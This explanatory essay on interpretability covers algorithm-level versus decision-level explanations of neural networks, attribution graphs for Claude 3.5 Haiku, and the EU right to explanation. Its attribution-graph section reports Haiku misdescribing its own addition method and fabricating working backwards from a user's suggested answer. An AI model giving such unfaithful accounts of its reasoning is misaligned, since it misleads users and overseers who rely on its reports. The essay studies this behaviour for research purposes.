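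Splitting the network into its parts makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Using the whole explanation makes the proof another 16 times shorter but lowers the guaranteed accuracy to 70%, although the networks are right more than 99.9% of the time.

The guarantee falls because a proof has to allow for the worst case in everything it leaves out. The rule about attention is only approximately true, because the pattern that favours larger numbers is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest in the same part of the network, but the weaker patterns are still there. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was better for networks that the rule fitted more precisely.

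Gross and colleagues found that small errors of this sort were the main obstacle to shorter proofs. That part of the network is the product of several sets of weights, and a proof that simplifies each set separately has to allow for all the errors adding up rather than cancelling. Suppose there are 100 errors, each of which adds or subtracts one. If they are random, they will mostly cancel and total around 10, but a proof without information about how they combine has to allow for 100. In their proofs, the allowance was so much larger than the real error that the guarantee became worthless.

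They speculate that there is often no short explanation a person could understand for why such errors cancel out. If so, there will be networks whose algorithm anyone can learn in a minute, but nobody can prove without a lot of computation that the network follows it. Creel pointed out this gap between knowing an algorithm and knowing that a program follows it, and here it appears in a network with fewer than 10,000 weights.

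The method has one big advantage over the blank sheet, which is that it works even if the person has another way of getting the answers. Anyone can find the largest of four numbers, but that skill doesn't help them shorten a proof about the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade any account of a network's mechanism, however researchers found it, on both accuracy and simplicity.

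### A network that plans

People already knew how to add numbers and find a maximum. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network that learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The network learned by trial and error, and nobody gave it a method for planning.

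Its memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected them all and found 20 that store the routes of boxes. For example, a high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed right, perhaps many moves later. Ten more store the player's route, and 29 combine several directions.

The network builds its plans out of these channels. It begins by marking a few squares next to each box and each target. At every step of its calculation, it extends the routes by a square or so, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. Routes continue in a straight line and turn only when they have to. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it, so another route can take over. When two directions compete for the same square,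 each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their labels by stopping channels from carrying information from one step to the next. The share of levels the network solved dropped by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 channels that store routes, and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37. They also edited the channels to try to make the network choose a different move. This worked in 86% of cases for the box channels but only 53% for the player channels, mainly because the player channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

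Knowing the algorithm let the researchers change the network's behavior in ways that would be hard to think of from watching it play. They made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, which let the network solve a 40 × 40 level although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They also worked out that the network takes short routes because a short route usually joins up first and then suppresses its rivals, even though the stored numbers contain no measure of a route's length. They used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

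Someone could learn this outline in an afternoon and often work out the network's plan by drawing arrows on a grid, but not reliably. When going down then right is as good as going right then down, the network's choice depends on small differences in its weights, which the outline doesn't include. The researchers also couldn't find a meaning for 21 of the 96 channels, and they describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering.

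As with addition, a good Sokoban player could solve the same levels without knowing any of this. But the player and the network might solve a level with different moves, or only one of them might solve it, so their outputs reveal more about the method than the answer 17 does for addition.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

All these researchers judged for themselves whether they understood a network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead taught something from AlphaZero's network to four chess grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, and then tested them without the network. Their experiment is the closest anyone has come to running Barnett's test.

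The researchers searched the network's internal activity for patterns that went with particular plans, and called these patterns concepts. To find ones that people might not already know, they kept only those more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. They also dropped any concept that they couldn't teach to another AI system. For each remaining concept, they picked positions in which it was strongly present and used them as puzzles, without naming the concept or putting it into words.

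The grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles on their own. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and some of its calculations. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts, without help. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
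| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but these percentages come from small numbers of puzzles. Each player saw three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage, so each test had 12 or 16 puzzles. Together, the players went from about 13 correct answers out of 52 to about 24. The paper describes no control group that solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the gain could have come from practice or from an easier second set. The researchers admit that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty.

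The players' comments are some evidence that they learned something. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero's plan was to move it first to a more aggressive square, to provoke a pawn move that would weaken the defences around Black's king, and then retreat it to the grandmaster's square. The grandmaster called this clever once he had seen it. He had solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson, and he solved two of four new ones afterwards. But another player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson and missed it in a related one afterwards. Several players mentioned the right move in their notes and then played a different one.

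Even if the whole gain is real, the grandmasters learned a few of AlphaZero's ideas, not its algorithm. They couldn't have written down the network's evaluation of a position, which is the step where a person with blank paper gets stuck. The test also can't show whether they found a move by using AlphaZero's ideas or through their own analysis, which is quite possible for players this strong. It does show that a person can learn some of a superhuman program's ideas without being able to run the program.

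### Larger networks

As of 2026, complete accounts of a trained network's algorithm still seem to exist only for toy networks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes modular addition as fully reverse-engineered, which is fair for networks that use the Clock or Pizza algorithm but not for those that Zhong and colleagues set aside. The network that Nanda and colleagues explained has a little over 225,000 weights and seems to be among the largest for which researchers claim to know the whole algorithm.

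Taufeeque and colleagues believe their account is "the most detailed description of a neural network of this complexity", but it is incomplete. They point out that researchers studying large language models explain simpler algorithms in much bigger networks, often for one prompt at a time, as with attribution graphs. Nobody appears to claim a complete account of any commercial language model.

More researchers and better tools would help, but there is also an argument that no tool could work on every network. It uses a type of logic puzzle in which the solver has to answer a list of yes-or-no questions so as to satisfy every one of m rules. Each rule lists three conditions, and at least one of them must hold. It is easy to build a small network that checks whether a set of answers solves the puzzle. Write ReLU(z) for the simple function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative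 ones into 0. Then

rule = 1 − ReLU(1 − the number of its conditions that hold)

output = ReLU(the number of rules satisfied − (m − 1))

Each rule comes out as 1 if the answers satisfy it and 0 if they don't, and the output is 1 only if they satisfy every rule. If the puzzle has no solution, the network outputs 0 for every input, so its simplest description is "always outputs 0". A tool that could quickly turn any network into its simplest readable form would therefore give us a fast way to tell whether any given puzzle of this kind has a solution. Computer scientists have proved that such a method would mean P = NP, which very few of them believe. Trying every combination is too slow. With 100 questions, a computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years.

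The argument is weaker than it looks because it is about the network's function, not its algorithm. This network's algorithm is easy to read, since it just checks whether every rule holds. With only a few dozen rules, a person could learn them and run the network on paper without ever finding out that the answer is always no. To make the algorithm unreadable, a developer would have to scramble it on purpose, for instance by building the network from encrypted or obfuscated code.

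The argument also concerns the hardest cases, which ordinary training isn't designed to produce. In practice, the difficulty can still grow very quickly. When MIPS finds clusters that seem to represent bits, it tries every way of matching clusters to combinations of bits. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three, and about 21 trillion for four. This is a limit of MIPS rather than of networks, because a cleverer search might avoid it.

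Sometimes a network looks unreadable only because people have described it in the wrong terms. Networks can also learn to multiply modulo a prime number, and earlier researchers found that these networks seemed to use every possible frequency instead of a handful. *The Discrete-Log Clock* argues that they only seemed to because researchers were looking for frequencies suited to addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. After subtracting multiples of 7, 3^2 is 2, 3^3 is 6 and 3^5 is 5. To multiply 2 by 6, the network can add the exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, and look up 3^5 to get 5, which matches 12 − 7 = 5. Ordering the numbers by their exponents reduced the many frequencies to a few, and showed that the network multiplies with the same Clock algorithm, applied to the reordered numbers.

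## Does knowing the algorithm explain each decision, or the reverse?

In a forum discussion in 2020, a commenter asked Filan to imagine a woman playing chess against a robot. The robot uses minimax, so anyone can learn its algorithm. Nobody knows the woman's algorithm, but she can give reasons for her moves. She moves her queen into enemy territory and explains that she doesn't see a checkmate yet but wanted to be more aggressive, and plans to bring her bishop in next. The robot moves its rook and explains that it analysed 918,912 moves and countermoves, and that this move had the smallest possible loss under its scoring system. The commenter asked which kind of transparency would help more in finding each player's mistakes.

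Filan answered that the woman's reply better reveals chess mistakes, while the robot's better reveals what he called cognitive mistakes. Another chess player could use her reply to give her advice, perhaps that her queen will be in trouble before the bishop arrives. Someone could use the robot's reply to improve its algorithm, by making it look further ahead. Filan also thought the robot's reply would apply better to other positions and was less likely to be confabulated, meaning made up afterwards by a speaker who believes it.

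If the robot had moved a knight, its reply would have been the same except for the count. The reply describes how the robot chooses every move, but the listener still doesn't know why it moved the rook.

### When the reason is the whole search

A person who knows minimax and the robot's scoring system could, with enough time, work out that it would move the rook. In Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher's terms, that calculation is an explanation because the move follows from it deductively. But it covers 918,912 moves and countermoves. Someone who asks why the robot moved the rook wants a small part of the calculation that is enough to explain the choice, and there may not be one.

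Sometimes a chess robot's move has a short explanation. If only the rook can stop a checkmate, every other move fails for the same reason, and one sentence can say so. In a quiet position, the rook move might score 0.31 and the best knight move 0.29, with each score coming from a different line of play several moves deep. To justify its choice, the robot would have to show that the opponent can hold every other move to 0.29 or less and can't push the rook move below 0.31. A short summary such as "the rook is more active there" would leave out lines that could have changed the choice. The robot uses the same algorithm in both positions, so knowing the algorithm doesn't tell you whether a particular move has a short explanation.

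The commenter also argued that simple theories of intelligence take far too much computation to run directly, so most of what there is to understand about a real machine would be the tricks that make it fast enough. For example, a chess program that abandons unpromising lines early may choose a different move from plain minimax, and a person who had learned only plain minimax would predict that move incorrectly. Filan replied that such tricks often have a mathematical structure of their own, so people could learn those too.

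### How hard it is to find a short reason

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, give an exact definition of a reason for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. A local sufficient reason for a decision is a set of input features that guarantees it. As long as those features keep their values, the output stays the same whatever happens to the others. A global sufficient reason is a set of features that is a local sufficient reason for every possible input. If f is the model, x_S the values of the features in a set S, and z any values for the remaining features, then

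local, for one input x: f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every z

global: f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every x and every z

Suppose a bank gives applicants 5 points for a steady job, 3 for savings, 2 for owning a home and 1 for having a guarantor, and approves anyone with at least 6. An applicant with all four has 11 points. Her job and savings are a sufficient reason for the approval, because they total 8 points. So are her job and home (7), her job and guarantor (6), and her savings, home and guarantor (6). All four reasons are true, and none contains an unnecessary feature. The only global sufficient reason is the full set of four features, because each of them can change the decision for some applicant.

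Bassan and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. A model has only one global sufficient reason with no unnecessary features, while a single decision can have exponentially many local ones.

They also asked how much computation it takes to find the smallest reason. An algorithm that runs in polynomial time stays manageable as the model grows. No such algorithm exists for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems unless P = NP.

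| Model | Smallest reason for one decision | Smallest reason for the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Harder than for the whole model | Easier than for one decision |

The bank's model is linear. To find the smallest reason for one approval, a person adds up the applicant's features in order of points until the total guarantees approval whatever the other features are. To find out whether having a guarantor ever changes a decision anywhere in the model, they would have to look for a combination of the other features worth exactly 5 points. That is easy with four features, but with a hundred features and large, irregular point values, nobody knows a method that is always fast.

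For a decision tree, the questions on an input's path are always a sufficient reason for the decision, but they may not be the smallest one. A sufficient reason has to rule out every leaf with the opposite answer, and finding the smallest is hard when the tree is large. Checking whether a feature ever matters is much easier. A computer can compare each pair of leaves with different answers and see whether changing that feature alone could take an input from one to the other. A tree with 1,000 leaves has fewer than 500,000 pairs, which takes moments to check. So a person can easily follow a decision and still have trouble finding the shortest reason for it.

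The whole-model problem can still be very hard when the model is a neural network. The output of the puzzle-checking network described earlier doesn't depend on any of its inputs if the puzzle has no solution, so checking whether any input matters requires finding out whether the puzzle can be solved.

These results don't show that a network's algorithm is easier to learn than the reasons for its decisions, because a global sufficient reason is only a list of the features the model ever uses. The earlier tree checks whether the number of yeses is odd or even, and its list contains all 20 facts but not that rule.

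### Tracing one decision

Researchers can also start from single decisions and try to build up an account of the algorithm. Some of the most detailed explanations of single decisions by language models are attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a diagram of which internal features influenced which others, and which influenced the output, on one prompt. (These features are patterns inside the network, not inputs like the bank's.) Anthropic published two papers about attribution graphs in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024.

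A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers first translate part of the network into more readable units. The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Train a substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, for the layers that process each token separately. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, but a penalty in training keeps all except a few hundred inactive at any token. Many of the features respond to something recognisable, such as Texas.
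2. Run the prompt, and add a correction wherever the substitute's output differs from that of the original layers. The graph shows these corrections as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.
3. Keep the attention patterns, which determine how much each attention head copies from each earlier token, exactly as they were in the original model on this prompt.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one, by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection.
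5. Remove the features that had little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
6. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
7. Suppress or swap some of the features in the original model, and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

The corrections guarantee that the substitute gives the original model's output on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. Without corrections, the best substitute for a smaller research model predicted the same next token as the original on only half the test prompts, though the researchers had left out the easiest ones. Evidence that the substitute and the original work in the same way therefore has to come from the last step.

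Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. Suppressing the Texas features and activating ones for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", so Haiku did use the intermediate step. But the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step path explains only part of the answer.

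Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. The share might differ for the prompts people ordinarily send to Claude. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing, and a trained researcher usually needed an hour or two to get the overall picture.

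The failures often come from the parts the method takes as given. Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, when asked what year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that step happened in the attention patterns. When a user scrambled the spelling in a request for malware, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to those words.

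Anthropic has since made its circuit-finding tools freely available. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the work, publishing their results on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has two main pathways. One adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 and estimates that the answer is about 92. The other uses only the last digits, and has a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which gives a number ending in 5. Together they produce 95.

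When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But they had also traced its answer in this conversation and found the same features as before, so Haiku had described the method children learn at school but used another one. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to add by a different process.

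Suppressing the last-digit features of either number disrupted the last-digit pathway but left the size estimate mostly intact, as expected from the graph. With the 6 suppressed, Haiku answered 98, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. With the 9 suppressed, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be faithful. It is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 gives the right outputs but not the steps Haiku actually uses. A reader who believed it would correctly predict Haiku's answer to any sum Haiku gets right, which is one way a self-explanation can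 help people predict a model without describing how it works.

In another of the experiments, a false account of the method also led to wrong predictions. Haiku had to multiply cos(23423), which it can't calculate directly, by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku's written working gave the cosine as 0.8, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Haiku's working consistently changed to reach the new one, which a reader who took the working at face value would not have expected. On a similar problem that Haiku could do, involving the square root of 0.64, the graph showed a real calculation, and Haiku reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

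These cases complicate Filan's remark about confabulation. Carrying the 1 is a general algorithm, but Haiku wrongly claimed to use it. The graph covers just one sum, but experiments on the model support it. The chess robot's reply is trustworthy because its programmers can make it report what the program did, not because it describes an algorithm rather than a single move.

### Why the graphs don't add up to an algorithm

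Combining the graphs for a million prompts still wouldn't explain how the model behaves on every possible input, because each graph depends on corrections and attention patterns specific to one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the substitute model to a straight line that touches a curve at one point and drifts away from it further along. The combined graphs would show where the model moved information in those prompts, but not the rule that determines where it moves information.

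The same step can also look different from one graph to the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. In another test, Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features that seemed to work in any language, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs. Counting the features that graphs share therefore underestimates how general a mechanism is, and Lindsey and colleagues treat their findings about generality as a lower bound.

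A graph also normally omits inactive features, even when the model gave its answer because they were inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that switch on by default when a user asks a question. If the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for familiar names suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "basketball". A graph of that answer won't show the suppressed features unless a researcher already suspects they were involved and adds them.

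Instead of combining graphs, researchers can look at the substitute's weights, which are the same on every prompt. For any two features, they can calculate a "virtual weight" V, the strength of the direct connection from the first to the second. But millions of features share the same channels, so almost all of them are connected, even pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. They looked at the strongest connections of a feature that makes the model name a game, and many had no clear relation to games.

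Their partial remedy is to adjust each weight by how active the first feature (s) tends to be when the second (t) is active:

adjusted weight = V × E[a_s × a_t] / E[a_t]

Here a_s and a_t are the activities of the two features, and E is an average over many texts. If the features are never active together, the adjusted weight is 0, even if V is 10. If V is 1 and s has an activity of 2 whenever t is active, the adjusted weight is 2. After this adjustment, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense.

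But the formula misses inhibition. If one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together, so their connection gets a score of 0. The averages also describe typical text. Suppose one feature connects to a second that is often active, but the two are active together on only one prompt in a billion. Their connection will usually have a tiny adjusted weight, even if it decides the answer on that prompt. Barnett and Filan both wanted to know what a model does on any input. Ameisen and colleagues say the goal is an account that holds everywhere, and that their work "falls short by only offering a locally valid attribution graph".

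Addition is the best exception, because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The researchers ran the model on all of them, kept the features that were active on at least ten, and could interpret most of the connections between them. For example, the features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both feed features for numbers that end in 5. This is much closer to an algorithm-level account. Still, the equivalent map for the smaller research model has 2,931 features, too many to memorise quickly. A person could learn the outline, but Ameisen and colleagues describe a collection of heuristics rather than "a coherent procedural program".

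The map also doesn't show when the model will add. Haiku's feature for adding 6 and 9 is active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helps Haiku predict the year, 1995, from the volume number and the approximate date the journal began. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for adding 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998.

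### Two accounts that pass the same tests

Researchers look inside networks partly to find out which of many possible algorithms a network uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests are strict enough to settle this. They call explanations identifiable if only one explanation can pass a fixed set of tests.

Researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check whether at least one input is true and whether both are, then answer yes if at least one is true but not both. Another is to check whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, then answer yes in either case. The two methods always give the same answer but calculate different intermediate values.

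To test whether certain neurons store "at least one input is true", a researcher runs the network on an input where this holds and copies those neurons' activity into a run where both inputs are false. If they do store it, the network's answer should change from false to true, as the algorithm's answer does after the same change. Méloux and colleagues tried every subset of neurons and found that two different algorithms passed tests of this kind perfectly, each in several places in the network. They also worked in the opposite direction, first looking for circuits that could compute XOR on their own and then interpreting them. Many circuits worked perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations.

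XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to catch a wrong account. A richer task would rule out more accounts, though a bigger network also has more places where an account could fit by accident. Zhong and colleagues distinguished the Clock and Pizza algorithms, so rival accounts can sometimes be ruled out. But finding one account that passes the tests doesn't show that no other would.

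Whether this matters depends on what an explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network contains a single true explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers should try to extract. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that a complex system has one correct division into parts. Biologists study molecules, cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which is the real level, and Williams and colleagues think researchers should likewise choose the description that best serves their purpose.

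That seems right for accounts at different levels of detail, but Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the kind of account the same. Their rival accounts differ on what the network computes to reach its answer. Someone who only wants to predict or change the network's behaviour could use either, as long as it works. Finding out which algorithm the network uses would require stricter tests, or accepting that it may use both at once.

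### What follows from what

A person who has the complete algorithm, and evidence that the model follows it, can derive any decision and check any reason given for it. If the bank claims that it refused a man with a steady job and savings because he had no guarantor, anyone who knows the points can see that this is false, since he has 8 points. A true reason may still be long, as the robot's rook move showed.

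In the other direction, a single decision can prove that a model does something, but not that it never does. Bassan and colleagues prove that if changing certain features could flip even one decision, every global sufficient reason must include at least one of those features. For example, if the bank refuses an applicant but would approve her if she had a guarantor, its model must use guarantors. But even if a guarantor makes no difference for a thousand applicants, the model might still use guarantors for others.

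Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs. They found that Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before it starts writing the line that will end with it. In about half the poems they investigated, they found features for the planned word. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the substitute model may have had no feature for the planned word. The graphs don't reveal which, so the successful cases show that Haiku can plan a rhyme but not how often it does.

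Correct reasons for every possible decision may not be enough for a person to learn the algorithm. The odd-or-even tree has 1,048,576 leaves, and the only sufficient reason for any of its decisions is the full list of 20 facts, because changing any one of them would change the answer. Someone could collect all the reasons without noticing the rule, although a person who knew the rule could write down any of them in a minute.

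## Should a person affected by a decision be told the reasons or the algorithm?

A bank that refuses a loan can tell the applicant why, or show her the rule it applies to everyone. Lawyers have argued since 2016 about whether European law requires the reasons or the rule. That year the EU approved the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes a decision about them without human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects.

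*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) distinguishes two meanings of "explanation". An explanation of system functionality describes how the system works in general, including the types of data it uses, its purpose and its likely consequences. An explanation of a specific decision gives the reasons for that decision, such as the applicant's score, the data that counted in her case and how much weight each item had. A company can explain only the system's functionality before a decision is made, but it can explain both afterwards.

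Their second category is close to what earlier sections called a decision explanation. The first resembles an algorithm-level account but can require much less detail. "We use your income, debts and payment history to estimate whether you will repay" describes a system's functionality, but nobody could calculate a score from it. Someone who passed Barnett's test could work out the bank's decision before applying. Wachter and colleagues consider this possible only when a company uses a simple model and discloses all of it.

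Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) concluded that the GDPR gives people a limited "right to be informed" about how an automated decision system works, but no right to an explanation of a specific decision. One of the law's recitals, or introductory passages, mentions such an explanation, but recitals aren't binding. An earlier draft included the right, and lawmakers seem to have dropped it deliberately.

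### The refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

The agency gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. This information suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand. The agency claimed that everything else was a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency still told her nothing more, but the Vienna city authorities, who had to enforce the ruling, decided that it had already told her enough, so CK went to court again.

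An expert appointed by the second court thought the agency should give CK the personal data it had used, its mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. With these, she could presumably have recalculated her score by hand. The expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the information.

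The Court of Justice, however, held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her data the agency used. A company still has this duty if its system is complicated. It can't meet the duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

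That second point counts against using Lipton's criterion as a legal standard. A person could follow a thousand lines of arithmetic to her score and still not know what to complain about. The objection is weaker for a very short formula, since a rule with four point values might well be the most concise explanation available.

According to the Court, the explanation is meant to help people contest automated decisions, as the GDPR allows, and they can't do this effectively unless they understand the reasons. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed something similar in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. A company can find such changes by running the model again with altered data, even if nobody there understands its algorithm.

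So the Court described a right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it reached, which is more than Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had found in the GDPR.

The court also rejected an Austrian law that generally denied people access to their data when this would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims a trade secret must now give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

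### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has its own right to an explanation in Article 86. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. That person may ask for an explanation if they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

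The relevant systems are those listed in Annex III of the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the list still includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud. It also includes systems that select job applicants, assign people to schools and assess claims for public benefits.

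Article 86 requires the organisation using the system to explain clearly the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank might have to explain that an employee refused the loan mainly because of a low score, and which facts lowered it. Article 86 doesn't require the bank to disclose the algorithm, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It will probably be used mainly where a person makes the final decision with a system's help, since the GDPR already covers cases like CK's.

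Article 86 still appears to apply from 2 August 2026, which European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) confirms was the Act's general date of application. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act that took effect in July 2026, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

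The Omnibus may have delayed Article 86 in practice, because the article applies only to high-risk systems and the postponed sections contain the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. Legal 500 also describes a transitional rule under which systems already in use before the new date fall within the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore argue that its existing credit model is exempt until the new date, and after that for as long as the bank doesn't significantly change the design.

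### One refusal, explained twice

The bank from the previous section gives applicants 5 points for a steady job, 3 for savings, 2 for owning a home and 1 for having a guarantor, and approves anyone who scores at least 6. A woman with only savings and a home scores 5, so the bank refuses her.

To explain its decision, the bank could write that it refused her because she has no steady job and no guarantor, and that it would have approved her with either. This is true, since a guarantor would have given her 6 points and a job 10. Alternatively, the bank could send her the four point values and the threshold.

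If she wants to contest the result, the decision explanation is probably more useful. Suppose she has a steady job but the bank recorded it wrongly. The letter would show her the mistake. With only the rule, she could calculate that she should have scored 10, but she wouldn't know which fact the bank had got wrong. She would need the rule, however, to argue that the bank's policy is unreasonable. For example, she might be self-employed with a good income and object that a steady job counts for as much as savings and a home combined.

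From the letter, she also learns that she can get approved next time by finding a guarantor. But this advice assumes that nothing else changes. If she finds a guarantor but spends her savings, she will have only 3 points. If she knew the rule, she could see that an applicant without a steady job needs all three of the other things. Neither explanation will help much if the bank changes its rule before she reapplies.

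Checking for bias is different, because one refusal reveals almost nothing about how the bank treats other applicants. Suppose 80% of male applicants and 60% of female applicants have steady jobs, and every applicant has savings but no home or guarantor. Applicants with jobs score 8 and the others score 3. The bank approves 80% of the men and 60% of the women, although its rule doesn't mention sex.

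The rule alone wouldn't reveal this gap. Somebody would also have to know which applicants have steady jobs, or count the approvals for men and women. The count would reveal the gap without the rule, and the rule would then show that jobs cause it. A refused applicant usually can't see other people's records, and the Court of Justice didn't give CK a general right to them. It held that a company must give protected data about third parties to a court or authority, which weighs the third parties' privacy against the applicant's rights.

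So a regulator or court has more use for the full rule than the applicant does. Similarly, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, think that a company should disclose source code and training data in a high-stakes lawsuit or an accident investigation, but that source code may add little to people's understanding in other situations. In one of their examples, a partly self-driving car fails to recognise a cyclist. The driver needs to know this immediately. An engineer investigating a crash needs a detailed record of the car's decision-making, which would overwhelm the driver.

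### Are the reasons the real ones?

The letter in the example is reliable because the bank's rule is simple enough for anyone to check. If the bank used a neural network, it would probably need a separate method to produce the reasons after the decision. Babic and Cohen (2023) call such methods "insincere-by-design" in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*. They argue that the explanations often can't do what their supporters want, which is to reveal the actual reasons for a decision, guide people who want a different result, or show whether anyone deserves blame.

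They argue in part that these explanations aren't unique. Suppose the bank also takes a point off anyone over 60. A 62-year-old with savings, a home and a guarantor scores 3 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 5, and the bank refuses him. It would have approved him if he had had a steady job, or if he had been 59. The bank can truthfully tell him about the job and leave out his age, and he will have no reason to suspect discrimination.

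Their other complaint is that the explanation may be unrelated to the model's calculation. This is a serious problem for surrogates, such as the trees in an earlier section that disagreed with their networks in 10–15% of cases. It is less serious for a counterfactual that the bank has tested. If the bank changes one fact, runs the real model again and gets an approval, that change would have led to an approval, even though the bank ran the test after the decision and the test doesn't show the model's intermediate steps.

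Babic and Cohen would prefer lawmakers to consider requiring interpretable models, such as short decision trees or simple scoring rules, where appropriate. They accept that this will sometimes mean using a less accurate model, and want people to face that choice openly. Tech Policy Press's *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* also concludes that a right to explanation is feasible only with interpretable models. It argues that after-the-fact explanations give people less protection than they have when contesting a human decision.

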